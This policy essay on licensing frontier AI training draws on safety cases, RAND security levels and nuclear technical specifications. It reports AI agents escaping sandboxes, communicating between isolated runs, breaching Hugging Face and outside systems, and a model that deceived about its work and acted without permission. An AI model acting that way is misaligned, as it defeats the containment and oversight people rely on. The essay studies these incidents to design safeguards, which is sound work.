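A license can require different safety evidence at each stage of training. Before pretraining, there is no model to test, so a developer may be unable to prove that the model will be safe. Before RL or an extension of a run, the developer can test the existing model, though not the one that further training will produce.

Before pretraining, the developer can offer a forecast and evidence about containment. The forecast would give the range of results the developer expects on named tests at each checkpoint, based on earlier models and the planned computation and data. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards could contain a model at the top of that range. It can test the safeguards by having existing models attack them. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has teams of its strongest models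 try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. The new model will probably be more capable than the attackers, so the developer should give them advantages, such as the source code of the sandbox (the sealed environment in which a model runs).

Several findings should be enough to refuse permission to start:

- an existing model escaped, and the developer has not fixed the flaw and repeated the test;
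- the top of the forecast lies beyond anything the containment tests covered;
- the developer's last forecast was badly wrong, and it cannot explain why;
- staff failed to stop a run during a drill.

Before RL, the developer can add evidence about how its model behaves. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation involved, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. The models were tested without their normal cyber safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack the infrastructure in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original conditions. OpenAI reports that Astra made no such attempts. A developer that wanted to begin RL from Sol could hardly argue that the model was trustworthy, and would have to rely entirely on containment. Astra's result supports a stronger case, but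 OpenAI designed and graded the test itself, and passing a test modeled on a known failure is only weak evidence about unfamiliar failures.

During the run, the regulator can set hold points, perhaps at fixed amounts of computation. At each one, the developer would test the latest checkpoint and compare the results with its forecast. The developer would fail the stage if a dangerous capability exceeded the forecast range, even if the model had done nothing wrong, because the developer would have shown that it didn't understand what it was training. It should also fail if there were attempts to evade monitoring or clear signs that the model recognized the tests and behaved differently in them. A missing result should count as a failure too, because otherwise a developer could pass by leaving out its worst test.

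Good results on alignment tests do not necessarily carry over to the next model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI canceled in September. The model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was more deceptive about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. A safety case that relied on the predecessor's good record would have been wrong about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI was testing less than a month later.

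Hold points delay training. If a 90-day run had three hold points of four days each, the illustrative developer, which loses $17.8 million for each day of delay, would lose about $214 million. It would therefore have a strong reason to prepare its tests in advance, and it would probably ask to continue training while the regulator read the results. A regulator could allow this where the model has no tools, since the developer can discard the extra training if the checkpoint fails.

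The developer would need new permission to extend the run, because the original demonstration covered only the original plan. The regulator should refuse if the extra training adds tasks that the risk assessment left out, or if the safeguards were adequate only for the weaker model. OpenAI hoped to put the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra through further RL. Under such a license, it would have to show why more training would remove the model's deception, since the training might instead teach the model to hide it.

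These stages only partly answer the objection. A model may gain a dangerous ability between two hold points, leaving containment as the only protection. The forecasts may also become less reliable as models grow more capable. If no developer could produce a convincing forecast for the next generation, a regulator that applied the rule honestly would have to refuse every application. Some supporters of affirmative safety would consider this the correct result. A government that did not want a moratorium would be tempted to accept weaker evidence and still call it a demonstration.

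### How a safety case becomes paperwork

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared between 2001 and 2005, with the defense company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have revealed the risk of fire from fuel escaping near a very hot air duct, and would have prevented the accident. But the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they just documented what they already believed. BAE left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, yet gave its customer the impression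 that the task was complete. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without checking the work properly.

BAE treated the Nimrod safety case as finished while hazards were still open, and an AI developer could easily make the same mistake. Its staff may believe that the next model is safe because earlier ones caused no catastrophe, and they will be writing the safety case while a very expensive cluster sits idle. BAE could not have treated the work as finished if each open hazard had counted as a reason to ground the plane. If a regulator requires only a completed safety case, a developer can supply one without resolving the hazards. The license should therefore put the burden of proof on the developer and make permission to start or continue a run depend on how it has resolved each hazard.

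Feakins and colleagues work in safety assurance, the engineering field that developed safety cases, and they think AI researchers have borrowed the name without enough of the method. They argue that most AI safety cases start when the model is finished and infer that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and a test such as firing birds into it is one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues warn that a case written at the end may become "paper safety," a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company has already decided.

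The proposed remedy is to begin the safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system goes out of use. The developer would identify hazards, assess and control each one, set an acceptable level of risk and record the reasoning. The findings should be able to change the model. For instance, a hazard analysis might lead the developer to alter the pretraining data to limit the model's knowledge of biological weapons, or to reconsider an architecture that would perform better but make the model's reasoning harder to read. A basic safety argument illustrates the approach for two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that differ from its developers'.

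They also object to separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. A license with hold points could have this problem, but the regulator could avoid it by requiring a single case that the developer updates at each hold point. A surprise in RL would then require the developer to revisit the assumptions made before pretraining. They also say that safety cases should remain flexible and that turning them into fixed standards defeats their purpose. This objection is harder to accommodate, because a regulator needs some standard that a developer can fail. Fixed requirements for containment and more open arguments about behavior would be a reasonable compromise, though it would leave the most difficult judgments to the regulator.

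Feakins and colleagues report that one AI researcher, Greenblatt, thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering evidence. Clymer and colleagues wanted regulators to review a "risk case," which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's defense ministry considered and rejected them. This doesn't seem a strong reason to reject an opposing document, given that nobody with influence had the job of arguing that the Nimrod aircraft was unsafe.

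### OpenAI's hold and its proposal for safety cases

No regulator has yet applied these ideas to an AI training run, so the best evidence comes from a company that paused its own training. After the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI halted RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned frontier RL run on hold for longer. On August 18, OpenAI said it was using smaller runs and evaluations to study the model's behavior, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead.

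In the meantime OpenAI imposed stricter isolation on software that runs code written by models, cut higher-risk work off from the internet, and extended monitoring to all RL training and evaluation in which its stronger models used tools. It estimated that the monitoring required about 20 percent as much computation as the activity being monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports experts' estimates that the computation OpenAI used to investigate the breach cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even $15 million is less than the illustrative developer would lose in one day of delay.

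OpenAI says it restarted the run on August 28 after putting the new safety and security requirements in place. Ten days earlier, it had said it was also waiting for evidence of alignment. It published Astra's test results in the same post, but presented them as part of the preparation for releasing Astra and did not say which result had allowed the large run to restart. An outsider therefore cannot tell what finding would have kept the run on hold.

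The hold did bind in that the run remained stopped until somebody decided it could proceed. But OpenAI wrote the standard, judged the evidence and could have changed its mind at any time. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development for a model at the "Critical" level, and lets the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations of its internal safety group. In September, after the restart, an agent in training got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. A demonstration should therefore include attempts to defeat the safeguards as well as proof that the company has installed them.

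On September 28 OpenAI proposed a more formal procedure. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company calls "an aspirational north star." It concedes that cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult to produce, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

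According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's safety case for a run would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another employee would look for weaknesses in the case and write a dissent, which the training team would have to answer. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto the run. The run would pause automatically if staff failed to acknowledge a priority alert in time. OpenAI would also prepare to pause all related runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermined the case.

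Each reviewer has a veto, so a single unconvinced reviewer can stop the run, and uncertainty counts against permission. The dissent addresses the failure that Haddon-Cave found if its author has enough time and no reason to fear the training team. But everyone with a veto works for the company and will know what a delay costs. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff. He wants OpenAI to count an attempted breach as an incident even when its safeguards stop it. He doubts that the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

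The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only RL and leave out internal and external deployment. They also exclude pretraining, so they start too late to meet Feakins and colleagues' demand for a case that begins with the first design decisions.

By November 18 OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment, or from there to release. It also said frontier training should run without live internet access. The reviews are close to hold points, but a whole training run can fit inside the research stage, so they do not by themselves stop a run partway through. On November 16 the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says one of them, Apollo Research, will examine claims including whether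 training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, and will publish two reports. Apollo's access to checkpoints should make OpenAI's safety cases harder to fake, although publishing a report is a much weaker power than refusing permission.

OpenAI now wants other companies to accept a similar obligation. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, have proposed common standards that would require a developer to show it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a set level of capability. For the first level, the developer would have to provide evidence about how well people can monitor the model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how these limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

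## Security requirements that must be met before training

Under a security prerequisite, a developer must secure the building and the network, and control who has access, before a training run begins. Unlike testing the model, this work can be done before the model exists. It is meant to stop people from stealing the model, whether they are foreign spies or the developer's own employees, and to contain the model during training, which means keeping it away from systems it has no permission to use.

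Some measures protect against both theft of a model's weights and a model that is trying to get out. For example, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Other measures, such as limiting how fast data can leave the cluster, work only against theft. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the hardware lets out no more than 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about 116 days to copy the weights, which gives the developer time to notice. The limit would hardly slow a model that was breaking into another company's systems, because it might need to send only a few kilobytes.

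A developer can't rely on alignment tests instead of containment. After Anthropic's models broke into outside organizations during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment that severe.

### RAND's five security levels

The nonprofit research organization RAND published the best-known scale for protecting model weights from theft in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins, and asked experts which kinds of attacker could manage each one. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a system should withstand. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

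| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Sample measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers making untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication; logs of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; guarded data centers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying; attack tests by an elite outside team |
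| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Stored weights on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight layers |

SL3 is the first level that covers insiders. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the report, explained why they are a problem in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. If 50 employees can read the weights, and the company can be 98 percent sure of each one, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. With ten employees it would be 82 percent. (This assumes that each employee decides independently.)

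At SL4, developers have to build the most critical protections into hardware because they can no longer trust software alone. The experts also strongly favored confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data while a chip is working on it, but it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time and thought developers would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. It gave only a loose estimate of how long the higher levels take, saying that some of the work "may require years."

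A regulator could not simply write "SL4" into a license. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND also said its lists of measures were not a complete standard or a compliance regime. The levels cover only theft of the weights, so a developer could reach SL4 and still have poor containment.

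Researchers have since extended the scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the top level into a standard for AI data centers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) defines five similar levels for the techniques that developers use to improve their models, and lists 44 ways to steal them. An employee can give away some of these techniques in a short conversation, so even a perfectly isolated cluster would not protect those. RAND calls its newer framework descriptive rather than prescriptive, so a regulator would again have to decide what to require.

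Developers claim less security than the upper levels would require. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic aims to be well protected against most attackers who try to steal its weights, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers." In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, and it postponed its trial of them from May to September so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements. By October 19 it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, but had not focused on physical security to match.

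### Why a run would have to wait

Installing new hardware takes much longer than writing a security policy, which a company can do in a week. A developer that has already equipped its data center for a lower security level may also have to replace some of that equipment.

Even security improvements that don't require a new building, such as changes to software and access rules, can take months. In April 2026, before its models' break-ins came to light, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defenses. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off pretraining and RL, and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before they could return to their usual work, and most had done so by early summer, roughly two or three months later.

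Anthropic's plans show how a security prerequisite could delay a training run. Its roadmap sets a target of July 1, 2027 for a long list of security improvements, including better physical security at data centers. Suppose pretraining of its next model would otherwise start in January, the month WPXI reported. If a license required the whole list first, and the work took until the target date, the run would start five or six months late. Under the voluntary roadmap, Anthropic can train in the meantime and aims to complete only "a strong majority" of the list.

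### One cluster under three license conditions

The wording of the condition determines whether a run has to wait. Suppose a developer is building a $4 billion cluster with a useful life of four years. Construction takes 12 months. Securing the cluster takes ten months and starts halfway through construction, so it finishes in month 16. The planned run is 90 days of pretraining followed by RL, and each day of delay costs $17.8 million, as in the earlier examples. All of these figures are assumptions.

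If a license only requires the developer to describe its security, the developer can truthfully write that the cluster will be secure in month 16 and still start training in month 12. Pretraining would then finish in month 15, a month before the cluster was secure.

If an executive must attest that the cluster meets a standard, the effect depends on the standard. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, describes a security program aligned with ISO 27001 and supported by SOC 2 Type II evaluations. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information risks, and in a SOC 2 Type II evaluation an outside auditor checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Both are useful, but neither requires protections that would stop a foreign intelligence service from getting in or a model from getting out, so the executive could probably sign in month 12. If the standard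 did require the finished protections, an executive could not honestly sign until month 16. A dishonest executive would sign anyway, and nobody might check the statement until the run was over.

Now suppose the developer may not start until an inspector has confirmed that the protections work. The cluster stands ready for four months, or 120 days, out of a useful life of 1,460. The idle hardware costs

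$4 billion × 120 / 1,460 = $329 million

and the delay costs 120 × $17.8 million, or about $2.1 billion. Adding the two would count some of the loss twice, because the chips are valuable mainly for the models they can train. The developer could use part of the cluster to serve older models, which would recover some of the $329 million but wouldn't bring the new model any closer.

If the developer had started the security work when it started construction, it would have finished that work in month 10 and avoided the delay. A prerequisite known in advance therefore affects which equipment companies order and whom they hire a year before the run. Companies face long waits if they plan badly or were already building when the government announced the rule.

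A regulator could also shorten the wait by splitting the requirement by training stage. Protection against theft has to be ready before pretraining, because the first useful checkpoint is worth stealing. Containment matters most when the model gets tools, usually in RL. If the developer finished its theft protections in month 13 and its containment in month 16, it could pretrain in between and start RL one month late instead of four, which would cut the cost of the delay to about $534 million. This works only if the model has no tools during pretraining, including in checkpoint tests.

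The inspector could cause delays too. If the inspector first looked at the cluster in month 16 and took two weeks, the developer would lose another $249 million. AI inspectors could avoid this by checking the work during construction, as the NRC's inspectors did at Vogtle. But an engineer can undo a cluster's isolation in minutes by changing a setting, which is not true of cooling pipes, so one inspection before the run is not enough. The license should also require automatic checks whenever the developer changes the network or starts a new kind of task.

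### The breach of Hugging Face and OpenAI's security halt

In the summer of 2026, two developers stopped some of their own work until it met new security requirements. The breach of Hugging Face led to most of these decisions. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got past network restrictions and communicated between runs that the company meant to keep separate. They compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems without anyone directing the individual steps. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) takes this account from a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly.

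OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorized traffic in May, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The company rebuilt the service that the agents had been using and erased their message board. The agents built a new board within days of evaluations restarting.

The agents escaped from the sandbox through a previously unknown flaw, so an inspector checking for known flaws would probably have approved the sandbox in April. The unauthorized traffic in May would have been a better reason to stop. The prerequisites should therefore include a strong sandbox, monitoring, and enough staff to investigate what the monitoring finds.

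Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume. The two-week pause in RL training was part of this response.

On August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which had played no part in the breach. The next day it halted all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The controls included isolation, limits on network access, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights, so they addressed both theft of the weights and containment of the model. The finding also led OpenAI to expand its safety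 testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

By August 18, some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements, but a significant number of workloads were still waiting. On September 1, after its largest RL run had restarted, OpenAI said it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It has said the security work brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but gave no figure.

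### Anthropic's pauses

The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on July 30 had a simpler cause. An outside evaluator had left internet access open by mistake, so the models did not have to break out of anything. The earliest dated from April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to the company from Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. Inspecting only Anthropic's clusters would have missed the problem, so a license would need to cover contractors that handle unreleased models.

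After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused internal ones. It also paused its higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings where models attempt tasks) for several weeks. It used the time to build classifiers that automatically detect escape attempts. In evaluations, these classifiers block the action, end the task and alert a person.

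By August 31, both kinds of evaluation and most RL had resumed, though some high-risk RL environments remained closed until staff could review them by hand or install a newer classifier. Anthropic asked outside evaluators to cut off internet access by default, verify the configuration before every evaluation, and have the model try to escape under close supervision before testing begins.

The two companies' decisions are good evidence that a developer can stop particular kinds of work, improve containment and restart much of it within weeks. A regulator could likewise halt the riskiest workloads without closing a whole company. The halts are much weaker evidence of how developers would respond to a regulator's order, because OpenAI and Anthropic chose the requirements themselves and decided when they had met them, shortly after embarrassing incidents gave them a reason to be strict. They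 might have resisted an official who set a requirement they thought excessive, especially if a competitor was still training. OpenAI's requirements also left a gap, since another agent got past its internet restrictions in September.

The companies made most of these improvements through software. Nobody has yet seen how a developer would respond to an order to leave a finished cluster idle for a year while it installed the hardware for SL4.

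### Outdated standards, checklists and access for researchers

Security rules still stop the attacks they were written for, which remain common, but critics of security prerequisites can point out that standards lag behind attackers. RAND assumed that capable states have methods unknown to its experts, and expected its lists to need correction. A regulator that had copied the 2024 levels into licenses would have had no containment rule when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. A ban on unauthorized equipment, however, would be as useful today as in 2024 against the $180 USB cable RAND mentions, which can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

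To cover newer attacks, the license can require the developer to withstand new attempts by skilled people and the best available models before each training run. Automated testing may make this fast enough to repeat for every run. Anthropic compared an automated attack system with outsiders who were rewarded for getting past its filters for biological weapons requests. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and took 24 to 48 hours, while the reward programs took weeks or months. However, this result may not carry over to a computing cluster, which is a different target from a filter, and no test can rule out an attack the testers can't find.

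Certification can also turn into a checklist. RAND warned that a very prescriptive framework may distract an organization from its particular needs. This is a serious problem in security because good protection in one place does not make up for a gap elsewhere. A developer that has installed 95 of 100 required measures may still have a second copy of the weights on an ordinary server.

Anthropic's review of its RL environments shows how a review can fail even when a company takes it seriously. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month, and reviewers had to recertify any that needed repairs before it could train on them again. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments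 stayed in training longer than they should have. The review was meant mostly to prevent bad training, but a security inspector with a long list of alarms could easily make the same mistake.

An inspector can guard against this by testing the result. Testers could try to steal a dummy file as large as the real weights, or have a model try to contact a computer outside the cluster. RAND's SL4 already includes attempts to remove weights, and SL3 calls for well-funded outside testers who can see the system's design and code. Such testers are scarce and expensive, and cheaper ones might just work through another checklist.

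The worry that strict security will shut out independent safety researchers is better founded. This happened in 2026, when outside evaluators could not run cyber tests on Anthropic's unreleased models while the pause lasted. Some of RAND's experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights, and a developer would naturally fill those places with its own staff.

Much outside research doesn't require a copy of the weights, however. Researchers can query a model through restricted software of the kind RAND recommends from SL3 upward. A license can also protect their access by requiring the developer to prepare a secure place for outside evaluators before the run starts. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which suggests that a developer can prioritize such work.

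Researchers who need to alter a model or study its internal workings are harder to accommodate. They might have to work on the developer's premises and under its supervision, which could make them less independent. But exempting them from the security rules would be risky. Anthropic's three incidents occurred in an outside evaluator's environment. Britain's AI Security Institute also reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. Evaluators should therefore meet the same containment rules as developers. Small research groups probably can't afford to, so a government that imposed those rules would need to provide shared secure facilities.

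## What nuclear technical specifications made reactor operators do

An inspection before startup cannot catch a safeguard that fails a month later, so the NRC also includes operating limits and required actions, called technical specifications, in a US reactor's license. These apply every day the reactor runs, unlike the acceptance criteria at Vogtle, which determined whether a new plant could start. US reactors have operated under such rules since the late 1960s, and their record shows what a license condition can make a company do during an operation it would rather continue.

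### The parts of the specifications

The governing regulation, 10 CFR 50.36 (eCFR, *Technical specifications*), requires six main kinds of content. Most of the examples below come from a template, the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (NUREG-1431). Each plant's license contains its own version, with numbers that suit its design.

| Part | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
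| Safety limits | Values that protect the barriers around radioactive material | Coolant pressure no higher than 2,735 pounds per square inch |
| Limiting safety system settings | Points at which automatic protection must act | Automatic shutdown at about 2,385 pounds per square inch |
| Limiting conditions for operation | The least equipment and performance with which the plant may run | Two working emergency diesel generators |
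| Surveillance requirements | Tests, calibrations and inspections | A test start of each diesel every 31 days |
| Design features | Materials and layout that affect safety | The spacing of stored fuel |
| Administrative controls | Organization, procedures, records, audits and reports | Written reports to the NRC |

A Westinghouse reactor normally runs with its coolant at about 2,235 pounds per square inch. It shuts down automatically at a higher pressure, and the safety limit is higher still. The regulation requires the operator to choose a setting at which the automatic action will correct the problem before the plant exceeds the limit.

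If the pressure exceeded the safety limit, the operator had one hour to lower it and stop the chain reaction, or five minutes to lower it if the reactor had already stopped. The operator then had to notify the NRC, find the cause and prevent a recurrence, and could not restart the reactor until the Commission authorized it. If the Commission was unconvinced, the plant stayed shut. A license condition requiring an affirmative safety demonstration would likewise keep a training run stopped until the regulator was convinced.

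Engineers derive the limits from the plant's safety analysis, which works through a set of possible accidents. An NRC training text gives a simple example: if the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the limit in the license is 1,325. The regulation requires a limiting condition for each of these:

- instruments that warn the control room of serious damage to the coolant system;
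- quantities and restrictions that the accident analysis takes as its starting point;
- equipment that the plant mainly relies on to control those accidents;
- anything else that experience or a risk calculation has shown to be significant for public safety.

The administrative controls resemble the documentation conditions in state AI laws. Most of what SB 53 requires would fit in that row of the table, while a reactor license also has conditions in the other five rows.

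### A broken diesel generator, hour by hour

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so the cooling pumps need electricity even when the plant is generating none. The standard specifications call for two connections to the outside grid and two diesel generators. Suppose one diesel fails its monthly test at 8 a.m. on a Monday, with the reactor at full power. The operator may keep running for the moment, because the other three sources work, but it has to meet these deadlines:

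| Deadline | What the operator must have done |
|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Checked that both grid connections are available (and it must recheck every eight hours) |
| Monday, noon | Declared equipment that relies on the failed diesel out of service, if the backup for that equipment is already out |
| Tuesday, 8 a.m. | Established that the working diesel does not share the fault, or started it as a test |
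| Thursday, 8 a.m. | Repaired the failed diesel |
| Thursday, 2 p.m. | If the repair is late, stopped the chain reaction while keeping the plant hot (hot standby) |
| Thursday, 8 p.m. | Cooled the plant further, to hot shutdown |

If staff fix the diesel on Wednesday night, the remaining steps no longer apply. If more equipment fails, the deadlines get shorter. If the operator loses a grid connection while the diesel is out, it has 12 hours to make a repair, and if it loses the second diesel, it has two hours. If three of the four sources fail, it must immediately begin preparing to shut down.

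An illustrative calculation shows why 72 hours might be a tolerable wait. Suppose a plant loses its grid connections once in 30 years, and a diesel fails to start one time in 50. The chance of losing the grid during a particular 72 hours is about 1 in 3,650, and the chance of both that and the remaining diesel failing to start is about 1 in 180,000. If the operator left the broken diesel unrepaired for a year, the chance of both failures would be about 1 in 1,500.

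The specifications are stricter about starting than about continuing. A plant at full power may run for three days with one broken diesel generator, but a plant in cold shutdown may not begin startup until both generators work. A training license could similarly require the developer to fix a broken monitoring system before starting RL, but allow a few hours to repair one that failed during a run.

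None of this requires an NRC official to act. If staff haven't finished the repair by Thursday morning, the license obliges the operator to shut down, even if nobody at the agency knows about the diesel. In this respect the condition is stronger than a regulator's power to object.

The rules for tests are more forgiving. In general, an operator that fails to perform a test on time has to treat the equipment as out of service. But it may stretch each interval by a quarter, so it can go nearly 39 days between tests due every 31 days. If it discovers that it missed a test even with that extension, it may take up to another 31 days to perform it, if it reasonably expects the equipment to pass and manages the risk of waiting. This prevents a clerical mistake from shutting down a plant whose equipment works. The same allowance would be dangerous in a license for AI training, because in 31 days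 a developer could complete a third of a 90-day run, and it would have much less reason to expect a good test result.

### The fallback rule

The writers of specifications can't foresee every combination of failures, so a general rule, limiting condition for operation (LCO) 3.0.3, covers the rest. It applies when the specifications list no action for the situation, when the operator has not completed the listed action in time, or when the listed action is to follow LCO 3.0.3. Once the rule applies, the operator must begin a shutdown within one hour and reach hot standby within seven hours, hot shutdown within 13 and cold shutdown within 37. The operator can halt the shutdown if it fixes the problem before then.

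The first hour gives staff time to prepare and to warn the people who manage the electrical grid. Operators are not meant to use it routinely for maintenance. According to the bases (published reasons) on the NRC's website for another reactor design, the U.S. EPR, operators should not use the rule as an "operational convenience" to take both copies of a safety system out of service.

The rule's main value is that an unforeseen situation leads to a shutdown. Under most of the AI policies described so far, if an agent does something that no threshold in the company's framework covers, the run continues until somebody decides to stop it. When OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorized traffic in May and did not understand it, a rule like LCO 3.0.3 would have required them to pause the affected runs until they understood it. OpenAI's planned automatic pause when staff fail to acknowledge a priority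 alert is a fallback of this type for one kind of failure.

### How often reactors had to stop

The best recent count comes from *Revise LCO 3.0.3* (2021) by the Technical Specifications Task Force, an industry group that drafts changes to the standard specifications. The task force reviewed ten years of licensee event reports, which operators file with the NRC under 10 CFR 50.73. It found that the specifications required 52 immediate shutdowns between 2010 and 2020, over about 1,000 reactor-years of operation, or about one every 19 reactor-years. This total does not show whether these shutdowns became more or less frequent over the decade.

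The count covers only immediate shutdowns. The task force notes that most shutdowns under the specifications come after a period allowed for repairs, such as the 72 hours for a diesel generator, so the total number of forced shutdowns was higher than 52, perhaps much higher.

It also leaves out shutdowns that operators began but did not complete. An operator notifies the NRC when it starts a shutdown that the specifications require, and files an event report if it completes the shutdown. The task force compared the two sets of records and found that operators completed only about half of the shutdowns they began under LCO 3.0.3. In the other half, the operator presumably fixed the problem or otherwise got back within its license first. If the same ratio held for all 52 shutdowns, operators began roughly 100.

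These unfinished shutdowns are as much evidence of a binding condition as the completed ones, because the operator had begun to reduce power, or was preparing to, as its license required. Repairs finished before the deadline are also evidence, but they are harder to find in public records. An operator that fixes its diesel generator at hour 60 has no shutdown to report, even though it may have called in a night crew and flown in a part to finish by hour 72.

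The incentive to do so is large. Suppose a reactor produces 1,100 megawatts and sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour. Each day offline costs

1,100 × 24 × $40 = $1.06 million

and a three-day outage costs about $3.2 million. At that price it makes sense to keep spare parts on site and to maintain the diesels so well that the repair deadline rarely matters. A low number of shutdowns is therefore consistent with a rule that changes operators' behavior a lot, and also with one that hardly matters. The deadline itself suggests the first, since an operator without one could wait for the next refueling outage to fix a diesel that it hardly ever uses.

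The task force represents operators and was arguing for a looser rule, so it had reason to present forced shutdowns as rare and often unnecessary. But its count is probably sound, because it comes from reports that operators must file.

### Who can change the limits

Once the NRC approves a plant's technical specifications, they become an attachment to its license. To change them, the operator has to apply for a license amendment, which the NRC has to approve before the change takes effect.

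Under 10 CFR 50.59, an operator may make many other changes to the plant or its procedures without prior approval, unless a change would affect the technical specifications or fail any of eight tests. One test is whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident. The operator records its reasoning and sends the NRC a summary of such changes at least every two years. It could probably fit a different model of fuel pump to a diesel this way, but it would need a license amendment to have 96 hours to repair the diesel instead of 72.

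Operators have gained a little more discretion over the years. In March 2009 the NRC approved a standard change that lets operators control the intervals between tests themselves (NRC 2015). An operator with this option still needs an amendment to drop a test, but it can decide to start a diesel less often than every 31 days if it follows an approved program. Operators can also revise the explanatory text that accompanies the specifications, since it is not part of them.

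AI developers' safety policies have no equivalent of a license amendment. They resemble a plant where the operator can make every change under 50.59 and also writes the eight tests. For example, Anthropic did not need anyone else's agreement to postpone its trial of isolated networks. A nuclear operator would have had to persuade the NRC before moving a deadline in its specifications, even with a good reason.

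Requiring a license amendment for every change to an AI safeguard would be too strict, because a developer that found a better way to detect escape attempts might have to wait months to use it. A compromise modeled on the nuclear division of labor would fix the level of protection, the repair deadlines and the duty to halt in the license, and let the developer replace its tools without an amendment as long as they still met that level.

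### Waivers and longer repair times

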